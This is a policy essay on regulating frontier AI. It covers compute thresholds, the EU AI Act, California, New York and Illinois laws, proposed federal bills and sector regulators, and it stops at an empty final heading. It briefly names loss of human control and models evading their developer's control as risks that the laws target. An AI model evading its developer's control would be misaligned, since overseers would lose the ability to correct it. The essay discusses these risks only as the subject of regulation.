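A law for the most capable models has to define them. Capability would be the natural measure, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a company wants to know its duties before it pays for training. Legislators have therefore mostly chosen a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which extra rules apply. Developers can estimate the amount with a short formula:

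training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For every token, the computer carries out about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

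6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, was about this size. Its training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but below the 10²⁶ that the American state laws use, so its developer has extra duties in the EU but none under California's frontier law. A developer would have to train a model of this size on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

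The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. A model that stores 2 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations for the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall just under the European threshold, even though it would be five times as large as the first model.

Critics have three more serious complaints. The first is that training methods keep improving, so a fixed amount of computation produces more capability each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (plausibly 5 to 14). At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth of the computation after about 27 months, and would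 then be outside the state laws altogether.

Developers can also improve results by using more computation when the model runs, which a threshold for training computation does not count. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a user has the 400-billion-parameter model make a thousand attempts at a hard problem, each a million tokens long. That takes 8 × 10²⁰ operations, about 0.002% of what the training took, yet the thousand attempts may solve a problem that one attempt would not.

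Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one, is probably the most awkward case. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the large model's total, yet the small model may acquire a good share of the large one's abilities. The AI Act's preamble says that computation spent on generating synthetic training data counts towards the total. If the large model generated all 2 trillion tokens, that would add 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the small model would still be far below the European threshold.

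Sara Hooker, one of Anderljung's co-authors in 2023, concluded a year later in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work as governments have written them. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them only as a first filter. A developer can calculate the amount of computation before training starts, an outsider can check it roughly from the number of chips, and a threshold excludes nearly every company from further attention. They argued that regulators should then use better evidence, such as capability tests, to decide which requirements should apply to a model.

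The defence is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers only have to do some testing and paperwork. But the threshold can also miss dangerous models below it, so someone must be able to bring those under the rules. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a model under 10²⁵ operations on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users, and can change the threshold itself. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. In California, by contrast, legislators responded to opposition by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust the law by regulation, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The complaint about distillation therefore applies more strongly to the Californian law than to the European one.

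### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes applying the law to large AI developers instead of to particular models or uses. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research or on computation. The paper argues that regulating models and regulating uses both face serious objections, and that rules for uses can be just as burdensome as rules for models, and often more so.

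The proposal suits the way these companies work. A frontier developer has many models, including unfinished, internal and distilled models and old ones with new tools attached. Security against theft, honesty towards regulators and the treatment of employees who raise concerns are matters for the whole organisation, so it would be strange to regulate them one model at a time. Banking supervisors already examine a bank as a whole as well as its individual loans. If a company covered by the law used 3.6 × 10²³ operations to produce a distilled model, the company's safety duties could extend to that model without a new threshold.

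A company's revenue or spending is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous its models are. A revenue test would miss a start-up with several billion dollars of investment and no product, though a test based on research spending would not. A retailer with huge sales might train one unremarkable model and fall under rules meant for OpenAI. Once a model is public for anyone to download, a small firm could improve it into something dangerous while spending less than any sensible threshold.

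California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) combines a computation threshold with a revenue threshold. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the requirements apply only when both conditions hold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A proposal in Michigan sets thresholds for spending instead of computation. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

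Requiring companies to meet both conditions keeps the law narrow, because each condition excludes some companies that the other would catch unnecessarily. But it doesn't help with companies that either condition misses. Most of SB 53 doesn't apply to a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or to a very large company with the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model.

### What the EU requires

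The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, partly by having testers attack it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

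Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the code to show compliance, while others must show it in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under the safety chapter, every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept and what level of capability would require stronger safeguards. It tests the model against those levels and sends the AI Office a report before release. It must normally involve independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be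 safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Deadlines for first reports of serious incidents depend on the damage: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, and ten for a death.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on these duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the model in the worked example, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than most customers will ever use.

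The Commission can ask for information, run its own evaluations, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not approve models before release. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules are weakest in letting each company set its own level of acceptable risk. The AI Office can object that the level is too high, but the law sets no numerical limit to compare it with.

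### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 came out of a similar compromise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state, recommended "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues describe the dilemma behind that phrase, which is that a government that acts early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose enough information for the state to check those precautions and for later legislators to learn from.

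Since January 2026, a large frontier developer has had to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not require models to be approved or to meet a particular level of safety.

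Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* notes that much of this turns practices the major companies already claim to follow into law. That makes some difference, because a company can drop a voluntary promise in a bad quarter but now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its published framework. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, however, $1 million is about an hour's sales, and reputational harm probably matters more. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

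New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally broader. According to the Reason Foundation, the original bill also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, a provision aimed at distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that amendments bring it close to California's law. It applies from January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than California usually allows, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

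Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Like the other two laws, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but it also requires an annual audit by an outside body. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the Assembly's analysis, but legislators dropped the requirement.

The value of an audit depends on the question the auditor has to answer. If a framework promises "periodic" tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a company that runs them once a year can pass an audit that only checks compliance with the framework, even if it releases a new model every two months. Only an auditor who judges whether the framework is good enough would object. That takes more expertise, and somebody has to decide what "good enough" means, which the state laws have mostly left to the companies.

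CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that companies write, publish and follow. There is more agreement on the form of the rules than on how strict they should be, and the debate has since shifted to whether a government should be able to block a model's release.

### Licensing and the three federal bills

Regulators could license frontier models as they do medicines. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in 2023, and in 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce.

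An informal version of government approval before release already exists. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models in 2026 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, after sharing the partners' names with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration then gave the "green light" for a broad launch. No statute required this process, and no published test determined when the models were ready.

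As of early December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to replace this arrangement, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that all three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

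| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can stop a release | The government, by blocking a dangerous model | The government, by withholding approval | The Secretary of Commerce |
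| What is binding | Evaluation, but no federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since it began in June as part of a long discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, written by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. That draft would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July the two introduced its core as a separate bill. Under the July bill, an auditor would certify that a large developer followed its own framework, and for the very largest developers a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework was adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. A summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER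 Act Section by Section* (2026), gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. The July bill still barred states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects.

The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. It keeps the independent verifiers and the government's power to block a model. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers would therefore still decide, within the limits of their licences, whether a framework is adequate.

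MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the only one of the three with a full licensing regime. A licence and a power to block differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. If a developer finishes a model in March and the regulator is short of staff until June, the developer has to wait under MONITOR, so the company bears the burden of the delay. FRONTIER lets the developer release the model in the meantime, which leaves the public exposed unless the regulator finds the danger and acts in time.

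The SAFE AI Act is the strictest in other respects. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, which addresses the complaint that other laws' requirements start too late. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

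The discussion draft's sponsors present it more modestly. In a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the draft's one Republican backer, emphasises clear rules and outside checks. The provisions may still change.

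Any of the three would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects that requirement to favour lighter rules. The GPT-5.6 episode complicates this forecast, because the same administration has been deciding on releases without a statute.

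### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Large companies can benefit from rules that they find easy to satisfy. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the fact that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation". A sceptic would take that as a warning that the rules might favour those companies.

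Sceptics are partly right that licensing favours large, established companies. If a licence costs $20 million a year in staff, tests and lawyers, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.2% of it, while one with $100 million pays 20%. Delays also hurt newcomers more. An established company can keep selling its existing models during a three-month review, but a newcomer whose only model is under review earns nothing.

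But very few newcomers would need a licence. With Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, 10²⁶ operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour, before the developer pays for staff, data or failed experiments. The price of computation already keeps small firms out, and a revenue condition like California's would exempt most of those that could afford it. As chips get cheaper, however, a threshold that legislators forget to raise would gradually cover smaller companies. The more serious danger to competition is that licensing could restrict open models, which give small firms an alternative to buying from the leaders. A licence that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would in practice forbid them to publish its file. Whether that restriction is reasonable depends on how dangerous the particular model is.

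The informal system is no better for newcomers. A company can negotiate a release if its executives already talk to the White House, but a newcomer does not know whom to call. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, describes the present arrangement as "ad hoc governance" and calls for a transparent replacement that protects competition. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would remove much of large companies' advantage. The objection is therefore a better reason to design a licence carefully than to have none.

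### Whether the state has the expertise

Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for systematic assessment. If CAISI spent all of it assessing four important models a year from each of five laboratories, it would have $750,000 per model. That might pay for a small team for some months, but not for the engineers the laboratories compete to hire. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that a requirement for assessment before release would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry out the assessments. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the July bill, makes the same criticism in its title.

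Supporters of private verifiers see the shortage as a reason to license specialists instead. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, rejects simply funding CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet". On this view, competing verifiers would invent better tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that verifiers must also be accountable for real-world outcomes.

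Before the financial crisis, supervisors trusted credit-rating agencies that were paid by the sellers of the products they rated, which gives some reason to doubt private verifiers. A verifier that depends on five possible clients has a similar reason to be lenient. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the June draft included a liability shield for verifiers, which would have made this worse. The government also needs its own experts to decide which verifiers deserve a licence and to notice when one becomes careless, so private testing reduces its need for skilled officials but doesn't eliminate it.

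Direct testing may be practical because there are so few laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. Ten times CAISI's present budget would be $150 million, close to the cost of the single training run calculated above. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this approach, but the regulator would need time to recruit staff and write standards. The act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start after 18 months. In that time, the computation needed to match a given model would fall almost fivefold at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

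## Relying on existing law and sector regulators

Opponents of special AI laws point out that medicine, banking and employment already have laws, and often officials who enforce them. Some of these opponents support permissionless innovation and want as few new rules as possible, whoever writes them. Others support sector regulation. They accept binding rules but want the authorities for medicine, finance, transport and employment to write them, because those authorities know the settings where people will use the software.

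### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, now a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try a new technology without asking an official first. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the position as letting experiments go ahead unless they pose a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Many such laws already exist. A company that uses a chatbot to cheat its customers commits fraud, and an employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law, whatever software it uses.

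One argument for waiting is that officials know too little to write good rules early. The history of the EU AI Act supports this. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to work out a new chapter during negotiations after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and prefers rules for specific uses, combined with redress and insurance. Thierer, Castillo and Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, recommended prudence because AI was at a "nascent stage". That reason has weakened, so the case for waiting now depends more on how fast the technology changes.

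Early rules can also stop a technology from developing. Thierer's example is nuclear power, which regulators have "essentially 'precautionary-principled'" out of existence, according to R Street's *Weekend Interview*. This is an exaggeration, since reactors still produce almost a fifth of American electricity, and cheap gas also discouraged new ones. But air pollution from coal plants that ran in place of unbuilt reactors killed people, and nuclear regulators were not held accountable for those deaths.

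Forgone benefits of this kind are the strongest part of the case. Suppose a new medical program would save 400 lives a year and a review delays it by 18 months. The delay leads to 600 deaths, but nobody can name the victims, so officials face less blame for delaying the program than for approving a dangerous product. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on what it might find. If there is a 10% chance of a defect that would kill 3,000 people, the review prevents 300 expected deaths and does more harm than good. If the chance is 30%, it prevents 900 and is worth the delay. The argument is therefore a good reason to count the harm from delay, but it cannot show that advance review is wrong in general.

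Thierer accepts precaution when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Few dangers meet all five conditions. Requiring high probability rules out precaution against rare disasters, even when the expected loss is large. A crash on any particular flight is very unlikely, for example, but hardly anyone wants airlines to fly uncertified aircraft.

Supporters add that compliance costs favour large firms. In testimony to Congress, Thierer blamed over-regulation for the weakness of Europe's technology sector and warned that American legislators were copying it. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (2026) finds the European evidence mixed.

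### The case for sector regulators

A program that is right 95% of the time could help a doctor who reads every scan anyway, but it would be dangerous if it drove a car. Supporters of sector regulation conclude that the people who set the required accuracy should understand the field, such as medicine or road transport. As in the EU AI Act, they treat a system's use as more important than its technique, but they doubt that one statute can cover every use.

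Sector regulators also have powers that a new AI agency would need years to acquire. They can refuse a product, inspect a company's records or withdraw a permit, and they already know the companies. Harker (2026) makes this case for banking in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. Keeping a company under a single regulator also spares it overlapping demands, which is why the EU moved industrial machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements.

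### How the FDA clears an AI medical device

Suppose a company writes software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist. Under American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so the company's own description of the product brings it under FDA regulation.

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. Those in the highest, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. The stroke software is in the middle class. Its maker can use the 510(k) route, which requires showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the maker can request a De Novo classification,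 which also creates a category for later products. The FDA granted one in 2018 for ContaCT, a stroke-alert program from Viz.ai, and other makers can now compare their software with it.

The company submits its test results, including how many strokes the software finds and how many false alarms it raises on scans that experts have labelled. If the FDA agrees that the product is equivalent to an older one, it clears the product for sale. The company must then report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. The comparison with an older product is the weakest part of the process, because a company can obtain clearance without showing that patients recover better, and a mistake about the first product can carry over to later ones.

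Software changes more often than a pacemaker does, and device makers generally need to make a new submission to the FDA for a significant change. A company can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

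In a hypothetical plan, the stroke company promises to retrain its software on images from new makes of scanner and test every new version on 1,000 scans not used in training. It will release a version only if the version finds at least 90% of strokes and raises false alarms on at most 10% of healthy scans. A version that scores 93% and 9% can go to hospitals without another application, but one that scores 95% and 14% cannot, because it raises too many false alarms. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that plans are available under all three routes but that some changes still require a new submission. Adding brain tumour detection would require one, because it gives the software a new purpose.

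Because the FDA is judging one product for one purpose, it can hold the company to exact figures, while the EU AI Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy. Change plans also show that a regulator can adapt its rules, though slowly, to software that keeps changing. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022, and the agency issued the first final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

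### How bank supervisors govern credit models

Banks approve their own credit models without needing official clearance, and supervisors examine how well the banks manage them. The current standard for statistical models is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other federal supervisors issued on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

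Suppose such a bank builds a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The bank first judges how material the model is, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A model that decides on $5 billion of loans warrants far closer scrutiny than one that forecasts visitors to a branch. The developers may test the model on data they did not use to build it, including data from another period.

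Before a model is first used, validators normally check whether its design makes sense and compare its predictions with what happened to real borrowers. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 4% did, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it. Monitoring continues while the model is in use, because a model that worked in a boom may fail in a recession. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to have the model changed. A bank that buys its model should validate it too, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

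The guidance is not enforceable in itself. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out the hardest problems themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly addressed this on 4 November with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework covers these systems in lending, payments and customer service, and uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence". It suggests grading systems by the consequences of failure rather than by sophistication, so a simple program that can move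 money may need more control than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. But it sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own examination playbook in September, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

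A more basic limitation is that the April guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences, and a financially sound model can still treat applicants unfairly. For example, a model might wrongly reject 500 creditworthy applicants a year from one ethnic group. If the bank would have earned $200 from each, it would lose $100,000, which it would hardly notice, while 500 people would go without a loan or pay more for one elsewhere.

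Fair-lending law protects those applicants, but federal regulators have narrowed it. Five days after the guidance appeared, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed "disparate impact" from its main regulation on credit discrimination. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages one group, even unintentionally. The rule took effect on 21 July, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may interpret the underlying statute differently. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, state authorities and private plaintiffs will probably take over. Massachusetts has already settled with a student lender whose AI models could have disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

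Federal supervisors also raised the threshold for criticising banks. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked them to reverse the change, warning that it could obstruct the oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. In the same month, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. The tools that Harker describes exist, but new appointees can change how examiners use them without a vote in Congress, whereas weakening the EU AI Act required votes in the Parliament and the Council.

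### The United Kingdom, Japan and China

The United Kingdom has made sector regulation its policy for AI. A government white paper in 2023 set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply them using the powers they already had, and did not give the principles the force of law.

Britain has no recruitment regulator to oversee the CV ranker, but the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, has audited several suppliers of AI hiring tools. In November 2024 it reported that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and that others guessed gender and ethnicity from names. It made almost 300 recommendations. The office could do this without a new law, but it regulates the use of personal data, not hiring as a whole.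 In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, had identified recruitment as an area where no regulator was clearly responsible for applying the principles. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which its parliament passed in May 2025, imposes almost no burdens. It created a headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and then give guidance or advice, but the Act provides no fines. If a CV ranker in Tokyo rejected women unfairly, officials could investigate under the Act, but any compulsory remedy would have to come from employment law or another existing statute. This is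 close to what Thierer recommends, with an added office that watches for problems.

China has instead written binding rules for one application after another. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, followed by rules for deepfakes and generative AI in 2023 and for labelling AI-generated content in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is the main author and can issue such rules without waiting for the legislature. The 2022 rules let users switch off personalised recommendations and require delivery platforms to protect workers' interests when algorithms assign orders.

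Some of the Chinese requirements are unusually exact. Under a 2024 technical document, the provider of a public chatbot had to test it on at least 1,000 sampled questions and show that it answered at least 90% of them acceptably. The provider also had to show that the chatbot refused at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. These thresholds suit a regulator that wants to control political speech. Precise rules like these are possible when one authority decides what counts as harm. But the rules mostly apply to public services, not to models that a company develops and uses internally.

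That may change. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A general AI law was in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025.

### The gaps between regulators

The main objection to sector regulation is that a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a supermarket chain all use the same assistant, and an update makes it worse at understanding Spanish. The bank's supervisor sees some odd loan decisions, the health authority hears about a few poor summaries, and an employment regulator receives two complaints. Each problem looks minor, and no authority sees that they share a cause. Even if one traced the fault to the update, it would usually have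 no power to make the developer fix the model.

Even a well-regulated field can have gaps. A company that sells an app for diagnosing skin cancer is subject to FDA regulation. A general chatbot may give much the same answer when shown a photograph of a mole, but its developer can say that it never intended the product for diagnosis.

Defenders of sector regulation reply that legislators and regulators can close such gaps one at a time, and some events in 2026 support this. The OCC took less than seven months to cover the systems the April guidance had left out. California passed a law on companion chatbots that requires independent child-safety audits and allows an injured child or a parent to sue. Another Californian law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems when disciplining or dismissing workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and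 Privacy Regulation* (2026). Targeted laws can still be badly drafted, and California's chamber of commerce complained that this one had "overly broad definitions".

The reply works best where the harm is visible and limited, and some authority has the power to address it. A delay of seven months may be tolerable when the likely result is a poor answer to a bank customer. It is much less tolerable when a model can help people attack hospital networks, because the first incident could be very serious and the hospital's regulator has no authority over the model's developer. Frontier models are therefore an exception to the case for sector regulation, as the British government implied when it promised special rules. Most other uses do not need a single AI statute on these grounds, but they do need somebody to look for gaps and enough experts in each agency.

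### Federal preemption of state laws

In the United States, state legislatures have filled many of the gaps in existing law, which has led to a dispute over whether federal law should displace state rules. Opponents call the state rules a patchwork. For example, the supplier of a CV ranker and its customers must deal with a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits, an Illinois law on discrimination and notice, and Colorado's new notice rules. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, warns of "50 competing regimes" and argues for a clear federal baseline.

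The cost of complying with many different laws, like the cost of licence fees, is hardest on small companies. The burden is smaller where the laws overlap, because a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. The argument also supports replacing state laws with a federal standard, not removing them without a replacement. Preemption is also hard to combine with sector regulation, because states supervise most banks and nearly all insurance.

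Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the federal attempts to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. Two earlier attempts failed in Congress, the second of which Quinlan (2025) covered in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | The House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
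| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers tried to revive preemption | Congress did not adopt it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 set up a task force to sue states and restricted some broadband funds | No state law displaced |
| March 2026 | The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation to Congress |
| June 2026 | The Great American AI Act draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
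| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal law can displace laws like Colorado's | Proposal open to public comment |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right about the president. An executive order can direct federal agencies and may attach conditions to some funds, but only a federal statute, a valid regulation issued under one, or the Constitution can displace a state law. The task force could argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork, most of which comes from other states. The FTC's theory is that a state law gives way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. That is correct as a general principle,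 but the agency would still have to show that a state law against algorithmic discrimination conflicts with federal law.

Federal pressure may have had some effect even without preemption. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The suits were probably not the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the original law.

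A federal statute could preempt state laws as a ceiling, which would replace them all, or as a floor, which would replace only the weaker ones. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and California's law usually allows 15 days. The seven-day limit would replace both states' limits under a ceiling, but only California's under a floor.

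The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have barred states from setting stricter rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have kept state rules for deployers and protections for children. On 19 November Trahan's office called instead for federal minimum standards that states could exceed, and none of the three main federal bills would now override stronger state laws.

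As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute that broadly preempts state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a possible opening for a federal standard. A federal minimum standard would bring its own disputes, because state laws differ in kind as well as in strictness. Illinois, for example, requires yearly outside audits of frontier developers, while a federal law might rely on government testing instead, and someone would have to decide which protects people better.

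## Liability for harm in place of advance rules

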